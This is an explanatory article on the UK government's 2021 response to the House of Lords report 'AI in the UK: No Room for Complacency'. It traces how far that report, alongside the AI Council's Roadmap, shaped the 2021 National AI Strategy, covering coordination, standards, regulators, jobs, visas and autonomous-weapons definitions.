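# The UK government's response to the Lords report "No Room for Complacency" and the report's influence on the 2021 National AI Strategy

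## The Lords report of December 2020 and the bodies it addressed

The Liaison Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* on 18 December 2020. The report examined how far the government had acted on a longer Lords inquiry into artificial intelligence, which reported in April 2018. The government replied on 22 February 2021 and published a ten-year National AI Strategy on 22 September 2021. The Lords had asked for a national strategy, but so had the AI Council, the government's panel of outside experts, in January 2021. The order of events is therefore poor evidence of who persuaded the government. It is more useful to start with what the Lords had the power to ask for, whom they listened to and which bodies they addressed.

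### What a Lords committee can do

A select committee is a group of members the House appoints to study a subject. They question witnesses, mostly in public, and publish a report whose recommendations go largely to the government. Ministers have a duty to reply in writing, and the House of Lords lists overdue replies in its business paper. The committee cannot make ministers accept a recommendation, and they may reject it or respond by describing something they were already doing.

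The committee that first studied AI was a special inquiry committee, which the House sets up to examine a single subject. Such committees end when they publish their reports, as UK Parliament's *What did Lords Select Committees do in 2023/24?* explains, so they cannot follow up on their recommendations. The Liaison Committee does this instead. It is a standing committee that also allocates resources among the other committees and advises the House on which new inquiries to set up.

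### The 2018 inquiry

The House appointed the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017 to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired its thirteen members through what he called an intensive nine months (Hansard, 2018). They visited the AI company DeepMind and researchers in Cambridge, and met small technology firms. In *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (2018), the committee judged that the country could be among the world leaders in AI. It thought the real risks were more mundane than superintelligent machines, and wrote about prejudice in automated systems, large companies' hold on data and the need for retraining. It offered five principles for a shared ethical framework. It considered AI-specific regulation inappropriate at that stage, and said existing regulators should deal with AI in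 their own fields, provided they had the resources and powers. This approach is called sector-led regulation, in contrast to cross-cutting rules that apply to AI wherever it is used.

### The bodies that ran and advised on AI policy

Much of the 2020 report concerns public bodies, most of them new. Several of the ideas behind them came from a review of the UK's AI industry that the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall and the technologist Jérôme Pesenti wrote for the government in 2017. The Hall-Pesenti review listed data trusts first among its recommendations. A data trust is a legal arrangement in which an independent steward manages data on behalf of others, so that organisations can share it without having to trust one another. The review also proposed the AI Council and master's courses in AI for people without a technical background.

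The AI Council was an independent committee of experts with no statutory powers. The government took up the proposal for it in 2017 but announced the members only in May 2019, and the Lords wrote that the reason for the delay was unclear, according to *AI in the UK*, a commentary on the 2020 report by the law firm CMS. The council's secretariat was the Office for AI, a small unit of civil servants that ran AI policy and so served both the council and the ministers whom the council advised.

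The Office for AI belonged to two departments, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), whose ministers divided AI policy between them. The Government Digital Service, which answered to a minister in the Cabinet Office, was responsible for the use of AI inside government.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) advised the government on ethics but had no enforcement powers. In June 2020 it published an *AI Barometer*, which set out the opportunities, risks and gaps in regulation in five sectors, from criminal justice to social media. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was the regulator that enforced data protection law. It had no specific remit for AI, but most of the troubling uses of AI involve personal data, so it had already written guidance on how organisations should explain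 and audit their AI systems.

### A new way of following up

The Liaison Committee had previously followed up special inquiries by writing to ministers. In 2019, at the end of the first full review of Lords committees in 25 years, it proposed a more searching procedure. Lord McFall, its chair, put the review to the House that October (Hansard, *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees (Liaison Committee Report)*, 2019). The chair of a finished inquiry could now propose a short follow-up inquiry. If the Liaison Committee agreed, it would co-opt that chair and three other former members, hold two or three evidence sessions and publish a short report, to which the government would have to respond (UK Parliament, *New select committee on public services proposed*).

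AI was the first subject to get this treatment. When the Lords debated the 2020 report in May 2022, Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, said this was proper because the 2018 report had gained a worldwide reputation for excellence (Hansard, 2022). The follow-up had begun the old way, with an exchange of letters. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* lists McFall's letter to the science minister under 27 February 2020 and the minister's reply under 16 September, more than six months later, with the first wave of the pandemic in between.

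Clement-Jones returned with four former colleagues, one more than proposed: Lord Hollick, Lord St John of Bletso, Baroness Rock and the Bishop of Oxford. McFall said at the close of the hearings that the former AI committee would draft the report and the Liaison Committee would then agree it. The people assessing the government's progress on the recommendations were therefore largely the same people who had written them. They knew the subject far better than a new panel would have, but they also had an interest in finding that their advice still mattered.

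### The evidence

The House of Lords Liaison Committee heard nine witnesses by video link on the morning of 14 October 2020 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2020). Three academics came first: Hall, who by then sat on the AI Council; Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute; and the economist Daniel Susskind. In the second session the committee questioned Roger Taylor, chair of the CDEI; Simon McDougall, the deputy information commissioner; and Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. It then questioned two ministers, Amanda Solloway from BEIS and Caroline Dinenage from DCMS, alongside Lorna Gratton, the official who jointly headed the Office for AI.

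The participants were closely connected. Rock and the Bishop of Oxford declared that they sat on the CDEI's board, so they were questioning the chair of their own organisation. Hall chaired Kind's institute and was describing what had happened to her own review. No company or local council sent a witness, although participants discussed both repeatedly that morning.

The witnesses were mostly pleased about research and training. Wooldridge and Hall had told the first inquiry in 2017 that the country was desperately short of capacity, and Wooldridge now thought the government had done the right things and should continue. Solloway listed some of them: 16 new centres for doctoral training, 1,000 new PhDs over five years, 2,500 places on conversion courses and £50 million for fellowships. She also cited an index that ranked the UK third for AI, behind the United States and China.

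The witnesses were less comfortable about where the UK was heading. At the end of the first session, Clement-Jones asked for a one-word answer on whether the UK was as competitive internationally as it had been during the original inquiry. Susskind and Wooldridge said no. Hall said yes, but she named loss of impetus as the country's biggest risk and said it was nowhere near ready on skills. Kind said ministers had talked much more a year earlier about leading the world in safe and ethical AI. She contrasted the UK with Canada, which had required public bodies to assess an algorithm's likely effects before buying or using it.

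The academics disagreed about how AI would affect jobs. Susskind argued that the pandemic had made automation more likely, partly because machines do not fall ill or need to isolate and partly because recessions speed automation up. He said that about 88% of middle-skilled job losses in the United States had occurred within a year of a recession. Hall thought that firms short of money would delay the investment. Wooldridge expected AI to change most jobs rather than eliminate them. He gave the example of radiologists, saying that a leading AI researcher had proposed in 2016 to stop training them, and predicted that none had since lost a job to AI. He also told the committee that AI would not necessarily make huge numbers of people redundant, but that it would make people redundant. UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020)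 repeats the first of these points almost word for word among the findings but omits the second.

Public trust came up in every session. The 2020 report cites a BEIS survey in which 28% of people felt positive about AI, 20% felt negative and most of the rest felt neither. The witnesses agreed that people would accept new uses of their data only if they trusted whoever held it, but disagreed about the trade-offs involved. Kind called the choice between individual privacy and the public good a false one and said the real imbalance was in how much data served private gain. Taylor agreed with much of this but insisted that some trade-off would always remain and that denying it would damage trust further.

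### What the committee concluded

The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reprints the committee's numbered conclusions. The committee began its conclusions on leadership by commending the government for having set up "a considered range of bodies" to advise it over the long term. It then warned against complacency, saying the government should not assume that these bodies would work together without help. It called for more and better coordination and said that "it must start at the top". The committee used the word again about employment, warning that complacency might leave people without the skills for a changed labour market. Wooldridge had used the word that morning in another sense, about users who trust a brittle system because it seems to work.

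The first of the report's two main conclusions concerns coordination, and the hearings support it unevenly. Those who ran the bodies thought they worked together well. McDougall said "so far, so good", and Taylor said they were all talking to each other regularly. Others gave better evidence for the conclusion. Kind described councils that lacked the support to put central government's principles into practice, and Hall said the Office for AI found it hard to work across departments. Solloway, one of the two ministers in charge, told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that she had asked for a grid of responsibilities because she was not quite sure where everything sat.

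Dinenage defended the spread of responsibility across departments as a strength. She argued that if a single minister were put in charge of AI, the other departments might disengage, which she said she had learned from "bitter experience" in six departments. The Lords committee recommended a Cabinet committee, a standing group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, which partly addresses her concern. Its first task would be to commission and approve a five-year AI strategy. None of the nine witnesses had proposed such a committee in the hearings, so the idea appears to have been the members' own. It fits the emphasis on coordination that Clement-Jones said ran through both reports.

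The idea of a written plan had more than one source. Hall and Solloway both mentioned that the AI Council had already drawn up a roadmap but had not yet published it. The council's thinking was therefore well advanced two months before the Lords reported. Hall advised the council and gave evidence to the Lords, so any similarity between their proposals may come from shared people and evidence.

The second main conclusion was that the debate on ethics should move "from what are the ethics, to how to instil them". The witnesses nearly all agreed. Kind counted about a hundred ethical codes and guidelines since the Lords had begun their first inquiry in 2017, and saw general agreement on the principles. Applying them is harder. Taylor explained that fairness has several definitions and that any algorithm is bound to fail at least one measure of bias, so an organisation has to choose a measure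 and be open about the choice. Hall thought it quite meaningless to declare that AI will be used for good, and wanted simple audits that companies could carry out. McDougall expected many of the worst failures to resemble those in cybersecurity, where somebody has usually missed a basic step.

The committee did not think that moving to practice required a new law for AI. McDougall had seen no large gap in his office's powers, and Gratton, asked which uses of AI might need regulation first, named none. Kind did not want to rush into legislation either, but she named facial recognition, where the Court of Appeal had recently found the legal framework insufficient, and she and Taylor both named social media. The committee kept to its 2018 position that cross-cutting regulation could not currently tackle the challenges of AI. CMS remarked that the evidence for this position was not entirely clear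 from the report. The hearings partly support that remark, because the witnesses argued against hurrying, which is a weaker claim than that general rules could not work.

Besides the Cabinet committee and its strategy, the recommendations covered public understanding of data, data trusts, national ethical standards, jobs and retraining, training for regulators, a government Chief Data Officer, autonomous weapons and immigration rules for researchers.

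## How the government answered each recommendation

The government's response of 22 February 2021 opens with a letter to Lord Clement-Jones from Dinenage and Solloway, the ministers who had given evidence in October. It then reprints the committee's recommendations in groups, with a reply beneath each. In the letter, the ministers thanked the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence for the report, although the Liaison Committee had produced it. They said they took the warning about complacency seriously, and that the AI Council's Roadmap, published on 6 January, echoed it.

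The ministers wrote "we agree" on only one subject, autonomous weapons, and refused nothing outright, so the table below classifies each reply by its wording. "Existing work" means the ministers mainly listed work already under way. "Deferred" means they promised to consider the proposal or passed it to someone else to consider. "Not taken up" means they made no firm promise to do either.

| Paragraphs | What the Lords asked for | What the government replied | Classification |
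|---|---|---|---|
| 19–20 | Explain actively to the public how AI uses their data | Cited its National Data Strategy and a study of public attitudes | Existing work |
| 20–21 | Develop and deploy data trusts faster | Cited legal research and a new £2.6 million project | Partly met |
| 33 | Lead on putting ethics into practice, and challenge unethical AI elsewhere | Cited public-sector guidance; did not address the challenge to others | Existing work |
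| 34 | National standards from the CDEI for developing and using AI | Was considering the CDEI's future functions | Deferred |
| 46 | AI Council to identify the industries most at risk | Said several departments shared responsibility for automation | Not taken up |
| 46 | A specific scheme to train people to work alongside AI | Listed general skills programmes | Existing work |
| 60 | Sector-led regulation, with central bodies helping regulators | Cited two forums of regulators | Existing work |
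| 61 | ICO training course for regulators by July 2021 | Gave the idea to a sub-group, with no date | Deferred |
| 72 | A Cabinet committee on AI and data | Described how ministers shared responsibility | Not taken up |
| 73 | A five-year AI strategy | Was considering the AI Council's proposal for a national strategy | Deferred |
| 79 | A government Chief Data Officer | Named three other digital appointments | Partly met |
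| 83 | Align the definition of autonomous weapons with partners | Agreed with the aim and adopted NATO's terms for autonomy, but had no definition of the weapons | Partly met |
| 95–96 | Immigration rules that help AI research | Cited a visa route, fellowships and research agreements | Existing work |

### The Cabinet committee and the strategy

The Lords wanted a Cabinet committee to direct AI policy and the use of data and technology by national and local government. Ministers replied by describing their existing arrangements and said that sharing responsibility across departments would spread the benefits. Their one example was NHSX, the health service's digital innovation team. They did not mention local government, although Kind's evidence that councils lacked support was one of the better reasons for the recommendation.

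The reply resembles what Dinenage told the House of Lords Liaison Committee in October, but she was then answering Baroness Rock's question about whether the government should have a dedicated minister for AI. Clement-Jones called her answer the most sophisticated argument he had yet heard against a single AI minister. It is a much weaker argument against a Cabinet committee, which would have left every minister in charge of their own department. The ministers could have argued that officials were able to coordinate the work without taking up Cabinet time, but they did not.

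The ministers left open the possibility of a Cabinet committee. They wrote that the government was "currently considering" the Roadmap's recommendation of a national strategy, which would cover governance, including at the level of Cabinet committees. The Lords had proposed that the committee come first and commission the strategy, but under the reply, any committee depended on a strategy that the government had not yet decided to write. The ministers credited the idea of a strategy only to the AI Council, although the Lords had published theirs nearly three weeks earlier.

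Readers have interpreted this passage in opposite ways. The law firm Wiggin, in *Government publishes response to House of Lords Liaison Committee Report*, told its clients that the government would not commission a five-year strategy, which goes further than what the ministers wrote. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022), Clement-Jones later recalled that the government had not agreed to a committee but had, in response, committed to publishing a strategy. He was right about the committee, but in its February reply the government did not commit to publishing a strategy.

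### A Chief Data Officer

The government had promised in 2017 to appoint a Chief Data Officer by 2020. In September 2019 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee urged it to do so quickly. The Cabinet Office said it had delayed because it wanted the "conditions for success" in place first. The Lords were therefore repeating an old demand, and could have claimed only part of the credit if the government had met it.

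Instead, the ministers pointed to three appointments announced on 12 January 2021. Paul Willmott would chair a new Central Digital and Data Office, Joanna Davinson would run it as executive director, and Tom Read would head the Government Digital Service. None of them had the title, and the ministers did not say who would champion AI or ensure the safe use of public data, the duties the Lords had specified. They said only that the new leaders were reviewing the government's digital and data work, including who should be accountable for data. It is generous to call the recommendation "partly met", and Wiggin read the reply as a refusal. The passage was also stock text that appears almost word for word in the UK Government's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report*, a reply to the body that advises on ethics in public office.

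### Regulators and their training

The committee and the government had little to disagree about on the principle of sector-led regulation. Gratton had told the committee in October that each sector's regulator understood best what its field needed. The ministers did not comment on the principle and instead described two forums. In one, the ICO worked with the competition regulator and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Slaughter and May's *UK Government non-committal on Select Committee’s recommendations regarding AI strategy* dates this forum to July 2020, so it was not a result of the 2020 report. The other was an AI working group of 32 regulators and other organisations. The ministers also cited their planned law on online harms, which would give companies a duty of care towards their users. That law concerned services that host or share users' content, whether or not they use AI.

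The Lords wanted the ICO to develop the training course with help from the CDEI, the Office for AI and the Alan Turing Institute, and to have it running by July 2021. The Office for AI would then monitor how many regulators took it up. The ministers instead assigned the work to a new sub-group of the working group, chaired by the ICO and with the same three bodies as members. The sub-group would look for gaps and consider training needs, which "may result" in a course. The ministers dropped the deadline without saying so, and regulators would report their own uptake to the working group rather than being monitored by the Office for AI.

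The ministers offered no later date. They could reasonably have said that regulators should be asked what they need before a course is designed for them, that July was only about five months away, or that ministers could not simply order the independent ICO to teach, but they made none of these points. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, pointed out the missing commitment at the time. Even so, the sub-group described in this reply is the clearest direct effect of the 2020 report. It is the only new body or project in the response that the ministers said they were creating to take the Lords' recommendations forward.

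### Standards, public explanation and data trusts

To move from ethical principles to practice, the committee proposed two sets of national standards. One would cover the development of AI, including prejudice and bias, and the other its use by policymakers and businesses. Ministers pointed to existing guidance, such as the Data Ethics Framework, but this was for the public sector, and the Lords had also wanted standards for companies and consumers. The government was still deciding what the CDEI should do. The functions it was considering were monitoring AI, working with partners and testing possible interventions, and did not include writing standards. Ministers repeated their noncommittal sentence about the CDEI in their reply on regulation.

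The government said that the Government Digital Service would explore how to make the public sector's use of algorithms more transparent. This commitment was cautious and narrower than what the Lords had asked for. The government did not respond to the suggestion that it and the CDEI should be willing to challenge unethical uses of AI by other governments.

On public understanding, the committee had said that the government must explain to people how AI uses their data, rather than leave them to work it out for themselves. The ministers wrote of helping people to become "responsible data citizens", which leaves some of that work to the public. They also cited research by the Open Data Institute, a non-profit body that promotes better use of data, which had found that people lacked the words to describe what worried or reassured them about data. That finding is a good reason for the government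 to explain more, but the ministers did not announce any new effort to do so.

The government had more to offer on data trusts. The Open Data Institute had refined its definition of a trust and reported on pilots in September 2020. An AI Council working group was studying possible legal forms with the Ada Lovelace Institute. DCMS was starting a £2.6 million project to model, among other things, how data trusts might help organisations share the data they need to detect online harms. This is a fair amount of research, but the Lords had asked the government to deploy trusts as well as develop them. Dinenage had indicated in October that deployment was difficult because businesses worry about confidentiality when they share data with competitors. She had also said she was happy for the Open Data Institute to take the work forward, so the government seems to have handed over the lead before the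 Lords reported.

### Jobs

The Lords had asked the AI Council to find out which industries were most at risk and where their skills gaps lay. Ministers did not give the council this task. They wrote that several departments shared responsibility for planning for automation. Their answer on the Cabinet committee was much the same.

The government then listed many training programmes, including free college courses for adults, a £2.5 billion National Skills Fund, £8 million for digital boot camps and a £3 million digital skills fund for Greater Manchester and Lancashire. Most were for anyone who needed new skills after the pandemic. The AI apprenticeships and university courses on the list were mainly for people who wanted to work in AI. None of the programmes was specifically for the people the Lords had in mind, those in ordinary jobs who would have to work alongside the technology.

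Some of the text was also out of date. The ministers wrote that the government had launched its online Skills Toolkit "earlier this year" and was expanding it "today". Dinenage had told the Lords in October 2020 that the toolkit was already running, so the passage must date from 2020.

The ministers used job forecasts to argue that the Lords' worry missed "the bigger picture". They wrote that AI and automation would create many more jobs than they displaced, citing an estimate of 75 million jobs lost and 133 million created worldwide between 2018 and 2022. These figures come from the World Economic Forum's *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018). In October 2020, four months before the response, the World Economic Forum (2020) issued a new forecast of 85 million jobs disrupted and 97 million created by 2025, and warned that job creation was slowing while job destruction was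 speeding up. The expected net gain had fallen from 58 million jobs to 12 million.

The two forecasts cover different periods and both extrapolate from surveys of large employers, so the size of the fall should not be taken too literally. In the newer one, the World Economic Forum's *Forecasts for labour market evolution in 2020-2025*, the companies surveyed expected declining roles to shrink by more than emerging roles would grow (6.4% of their workforce against 5.7%). The NZ Herald had publicised the change by comparing the old and new totals when the newer forecast came out. Ministers noted in a footnote that another figure, an official estimate that 7.5% of UK jobs were at high risk of automation, predated the pandemic, but they gave no such warning about the Forum's figure.

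### Visas for researchers

The most obviously outdated passage concerns immigration. The ministers wrote that "on 27 January" the government had announced a new fast-track visa for leading scientists, which "will open on 20 February". They gave no year, but the response came out on 22 February 2021, so the opening date had already passed. The ministers had repeated long stretches of a UK government press release of 27 January 2020, *Boost for UK science with unlimited visa offer*, almost word for word. They kept its reference to the prime minister's promise of "last summer", so a promise from 2019 appeared to date from 2020. The passage misled DLA Piper, whose blog reported that the government had launched the visa that month.

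The scheme was relevant, since it had no cap on numbers and did not require a job offer. But it had been open for ten months when the Lords reported, so it cannot have been an answer to them. They had asked that *changes* to the immigration rules should help AI research, and a large change had just taken place. The response does not mention the new points-based system, which Dinenage had told them in October would start in January and favour people with scientific and technical skills.

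The ministers also cited a survey of leading AI researchers by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the University of Pennsylvania as a sign that the government's approach was working. The UK ranked second among the places where the researchers were likely to work in the next three years, chosen by 35%, behind the United States at 58%. But 44% of researchers in the UK said visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to working there. The American figure was worse, at nearly 70%, but the UK result still supported the Lords' concern.

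### Autonomous weapons

The government did change its position on how to define autonomous systems. Its earlier definition required such a system to be capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Few machines could meet that standard, so the government could say that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The 2018 report found the definition out of step with those of other countries and, as the campaign group Article 36's *Lords AI committee* noted, asked for a panel of military and AI experts to agree new wording. At first the government replied that it had no plans to change the definition, and it repeated this in 2020, saying that countries had not agreed on a common standard.

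In the response the ministers accepted that official definitions should not "diverge from our allies", and said that the UK had adopted NATO's terms. NATO calls a system automated if it follows fixed rules to a predictable result. An autonomous system decides and acts for itself in pursuit of a goal, within set limits, and may do so unpredictably. It does not have to understand anyone's intent, so the threshold is lower than the old British one. The ministers included a table of definitions, which this one condenses:

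| Country or body | Autonomous system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| UK | NATO's definition | No operative definition |
| NATO | Decides and acts towards goals within set limits, using its knowledge and a changing picture of the situation | None given |
| United States | NATO's definition | Once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human intervention |
| France | NATO's definition | Has no human supervision at all and no link to the chain of command |
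| Non-Aligned Movement (states that speak jointly at the UN talks) | None | Can select and engage a target without direct human control or supervision |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | None | Can select and attack targets without human intervention |

Clement-Jones called the reply "a complete about-turn" in a March 2021 debate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Bill Debate*. The description fits the government's position on autonomy in general, but the Lords had asked about weapons, and the ministers themselves pointed out that NATO's terms were not specific to weapons. The UK had dropped its unusual definition of autonomous weapons without adopting another. This removed the obstacle the Lords complained of, but left no agreed test for any future statement that the UK has no such weapons.

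The ministers had a reasonable case for caution, because aligning with allies would have meant choosing between them. The American definition treats a weapon that picks its own targets after launch as autonomous, while the French one might not if the weapon's commanders can still contact it. The ministers repeated the 2020 argument that there was no common standard to align with, but this time they left out the conclusion that the UK would not change, and promised to keep its definitions under review. It is difficult to judge how much the Lords influenced this. They had pressed the point for almost three years, but the ministers attributed the new wording to NATO, and a decision within the alliance would have been reason enough to adopt it.

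### How lawyers read the response

Most of the early commentary came from law firms writing for business clients, and their headlines differed more than their summaries. Slaughter and May called the government non-committal. It found the replies positive in tone but said they tended to acknowledge existing initiatives rather than offer new commitments. CMS chose a neutral title, *Planning for the AI landscape of the future* (2021). DLA Piper's headline stressed the government's commitment, though its post mostly summarised the replies without judging them. DLA Piper had a connection to the subject at least by 2022, when the author's note to Clement-Jones's *Creating the best framework for AI in the UK* listed him as a consultant to the firm. Slaughter and May's reading fits the wording of the replies better, because in ten of the thirteen rows of the first table, ministers cited existing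 work, deferred the proposal or did not take it up.

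## What the AI Roadmap and the National AI Strategy took from the report

The government announced on 11 March 2021 that it would write a national AI strategy, seventeen days after ministers told the Lords that they were considering one. The Lords had asked for a strategy in December and the AI Council had done so in January, but the government credited only the council. That may have been fair, or ministers may have preferred to credit their own advisers. The council's minutes help in judging this because they start before either the Lords report or the council's AI Roadmap existed.

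| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2020 | The AI Council decides to write a roadmap |
| 30 September 2020 | The Lords open their follow-up inquiry |
| 14 October 2020 | The Lords question nine witnesses |
| 18 December 2020 | The Lords publish the 2020 report |
| 6 January 2021 | The AI Council publishes the Roadmap |
| 22 February 2021 | The government replies to the Lords |
| 11 March 2021 | The government announces a national AI strategy |
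| 22 September 2021 | The government publishes the Strategy |

### How the Roadmap began

According to the UK AI Council's *AI Council Virtual Meeting Minutes 11 June 2020* (2020), members discussed three matters on which they might advise: a government research strategy, a House of Commons inquiry into a new research funding agency, and the economic recovery from the pandemic. In each discussion, they returned to the idea that the council needed its own vision. They agreed to write one, with a "Roadmap" to explain what it would require. UK Parliament's *Government response to AI in the UK* (2021) dates the start of the Lords inquiry to more than three months later. Lord McFall had written to the science minister in February, so some officials may have known that the Lords wanted an update, but the minutes do not mention this.

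Work on the Roadmap was well advanced before the Lords heard any witnesses. The UK AI Council's *AI Council Meeting Minutes 17 September 2020* (2020) records members discussing how to give their recommendations the most effect. By 3 December the council had held more than 50 meetings with people who work in AI. Its chair, the entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub, expected to publish within weeks and said the document was already influencing policy, according to the UK AI Council's *AI Council Meeting Minutes 03 December 2020* (2020). She had an obvious interest in believing this, but Alok Sharma, then business secretary, came to the same meeting and thanked members for their advice, including the Roadmap, so the government knew something of its contents before the Lords published anything.

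The UK AI Council's *Executive summary* (2021) dates the Roadmap's publication to 6 January, 19 days after the 2020 report, with Christmas and New Year in between. The newest sources in the Roadmap's footnotes date from November 2020, which suggests that the text was nearly finished when the Lords reported. Someone could still have added a sentence, but the 2020 report can hardly have shaped the argument. It is easier to imagine that the Roadmap influenced the report, because the Lords had known since October that a roadmap was coming and the council had consulted Lord Clement-Jones, among others.

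### What the council wrote, and who helped

The UK AI Council's *AI Roadmap* makes 16 recommendations on research, skills and diversity, data and public trust, and the adoption of AI across the economy. Separately, the council said the government needed a national strategy to set priorities and a timetable, because it could not carry out all 16 at once. The council wanted the strategy to increase investment "for a decade and beyond".

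The council gave two main reasons for its advice. It said it was building on the 2017 Hall-Pesenti review, and that in most areas the UK should "double down" on investments it had already made. It also cited other governments' AI strategies. Germany had committed €3.1 billion to its strategy up to 2025 and France €1.5 billion up to 2022, and Scotland had started on its own.

The UK AI Council's *AI Roadmap* cites neither Lords report in its nearly fifty footnotes. The 2020 report came too late to be cited, but the 2018 report had been out for more than two years. Its absence from the footnotes does not prove that it had no influence. Hall told the Lords in October 2020 that the 2018 report "had a huge impact when it came out", and that she and Clement-Jones had since appeared together at many events (House of Lords Liaison Committee, *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2020).

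The council argued that no single department should lead on AI in the public sector, and suggested that a Chief Information Officer at the centre of government might provide direction. This role is fairly close to the Chief Data Officer the Lords wanted. However, the council did not ask for a Cabinet committee, and its proposal would have given the task to an official rather than to ministers.

Hall was the only council member among the nine witnesses at the Lords' hearings. Three other witnesses, Carly Kind, Roger Taylor and Simon McDougall, appear in the UK AI Council's list of outside contributors, so four of the nine had some part in the Roadmap. Clement-Jones is also listed, as co-chair of an all-party parliamentary group on AI rather than as chair of the former Lords committee. The council thanked the contributors for their views but did not record them, so it is unclear whether Clement-Jones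 pressed the case for a strategy.

### The announcement

Oliver Dowden, the digital secretary, announced the strategy as one of ten priorities for technology. His reasons, given in the UK Government's *New strategy to unleash the transformational power of Artificial Intelligence*, were new jobs, higher productivity, action on climate change and better public services. The strategy would aim for economic growth through wide use of AI, ethical and trustworthy development of the technology, and resilience through skills and research. It would build on the AI Sector Deal, a 2018 agreement between government and industry, and "consider recommendations from the AI Council".

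Goldstaub said the council was thrilled that the government had taken up its "key recommendation". Hall also welcomed the news, and referred to the Roadmap rather than the inquiry at which she had given evidence. Nobody quoted in the press release mentioned the Lords. Computer Weekly's *Government plans for fresh AI strategy* (2021) also linked the plan to the Roadmap.

When the council met on the day of the announcement, an official from the Office for AI described the strategy's scope and its "emerging vision and priorities" (UK AI Council, *AI Council Meeting Minutes 11 March 2021*, 2021). Civil servants had therefore begun work on the strategy before the announcement, and perhaps before ministers told the Lords that they were only considering the idea.

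The government had probably not begun work on a national AI strategy by the previous October. When Clement-Jones asked Amanda Solloway that month about the government's AI strategy, she said it would set out its plans through a review of defence and foreign policy, a digital strategy and a strategy from UKRI, the national research funding agency. "There are lots of strategies," she told him, according to the UK Parliament transcript, but a national AI strategy was not among them. The government seems to have decided to write one between October and March, when both the Lords and the council published their advice.

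### Proposals and outcomes

Nadine Dorries, Dowden's successor, told the House of Commons that the Strategy was the UK's first (UK Parliament, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2021). The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) has three pillars: investing in research, skills, data and computing power; spreading the use of AI across industries and regions; and governing it. The government wrote that the AI Council had played a "central role" in gathering evidence. It cited the Roadmap on teaching children about AI, on growing companies' trouble raising money, and on climate change. It also drew repeatedly on a survey the council had run with the Alan Turing Institute.

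The Strategy does not cite the 2020 report. The text and its 54 footnotes refer to Lords reports twice, both times to the 2018 one. The first reference is a footnote to a sentence about the importance of the Turing Institute and the universities to research, and the second is in the pillar on governance.

Its proposals can still be compared with what the government decided to do:

| The Lords' proposal | The Roadmap | The Strategy |
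|---|---|---|
| A five-year AI strategy | A national strategy, with investment for a decade or more | A ten-year strategy |
| A Cabinet committee to direct AI policy | Not proposed | Office for AI to oversee delivery |
| National standards from the CDEI | UK to lead on standards for governing data | A pilot AI Standards Hub, a CDEI plan for AI assurance and work on an algorithmic transparency standard |
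| An ICO training course for regulators by July 2021 | Well-resourced regulators that learn from each other | A study of regulators' capacities |
| Sector-led regulation | Sector expertise combined with insights from across sectors | Sector-led approach under review |
| Faster deployment of data trusts | Legal guidelines for trusts and other ways to share data | Support for data trusts and similar bodies, with a consultation on the government's role |
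| A scheme to train people to work alongside AI | An online academy and tax relief for retraining | Research into the skills employees need, and short courses |
| AI Council to identify the industries most at risk | Not proposed | Not taken up |
| A government Chief Data Officer | Possibly a Chief Information Officer | Data policy under the Central Digital and Data Office |
| Immigration rules that help AI research | Access to top talent from around the world | New and revised visa routes |

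The strategy's ten-year horizon is closer to the council's advice than to the Lords'. The Lords had wanted a Cabinet committee to commission the strategy, but the two departments responsible for AI published it, with a foreword from each secretary of state. The strategy does not discuss such a committee, although ministers had indicated in February that it would. The government made the Office for AI responsible for delivery, although Hall had told the Lords that the office found it hard to work across departments. Some direction would come from the centre of government, through a new National Science and Technology Council and two other new posts and offices, but their remit was science and technology as a whole.

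The outcome on standards was closer to the Lords' aim of moving from ethical principles to practice. The Standards Hub would coordinate British participation in the international bodies that write technical standards, most of them voluntary standards. The CDEI would set out who needed to do what to develop a market in assurance, which means checks, such as audits and certification, that show outsiders whether a system works as its makers claim. The transparency standard would cover the public sector's use of algorithms.

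However, this work also had other origins. Taylor told the Lords in October 2020 that the CDEI was already doing "a lot of work" on assurance, according to the UK Parliament transcript. The UK Government traced the transparency standard to a commitment in its September 2020 National Data Strategy. Officials had told the UK AI Council on 3 December that they were drafting ethical standards for automated decisions in government. The government still did not give the CDEI the job of writing national standards.

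The study of regulators' capacities addressed the same weakness as the Lords' training course. Taylor had said that regulators needed to improve their skills and that some were far behind others. The government was carrying out the study with the Turing Institute and the regulators. In the Strategy, it mentioned neither the course nor the sub-group on training that it had promised in February. That sub-group had been the clearest direct effect of the 2020 report.

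The government went further on visas than it had in its reply. It described a new route for graduates of leading universities, who would not need a job offer, and another for people whom fast-growing companies wanted to hire. It credited both to its recent Innovation Strategy. It also wrote about a shortage of skills but hardly mentioned the workers whom AI might displace. Only 18% of respondents to the council's survey thought the existing workforce had enough training in AI, and the government promised research into what employees needed to know to use it at work. This research is the nearest equivalent to the scheme the Lords had proposed for people who would work alongside AI.

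### The chapter on governance

The second reference to the Lords introduces the most important policy question in the Strategy. The UK Government recalled that in 2018 it had agreed with the Lords that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that existing regulators were best placed to act. It then gave four reasons for this sector-led approach:

- Most harms from AI are versions of older problems, so it is hard to say where the AI part begins.
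- Uses of AI vary so much that a general law would still leave the detail to be settled case by case.
- Existing regulators can respond faster than a new regime could.
- The effects of AI are hard to separate from those of other technologies.

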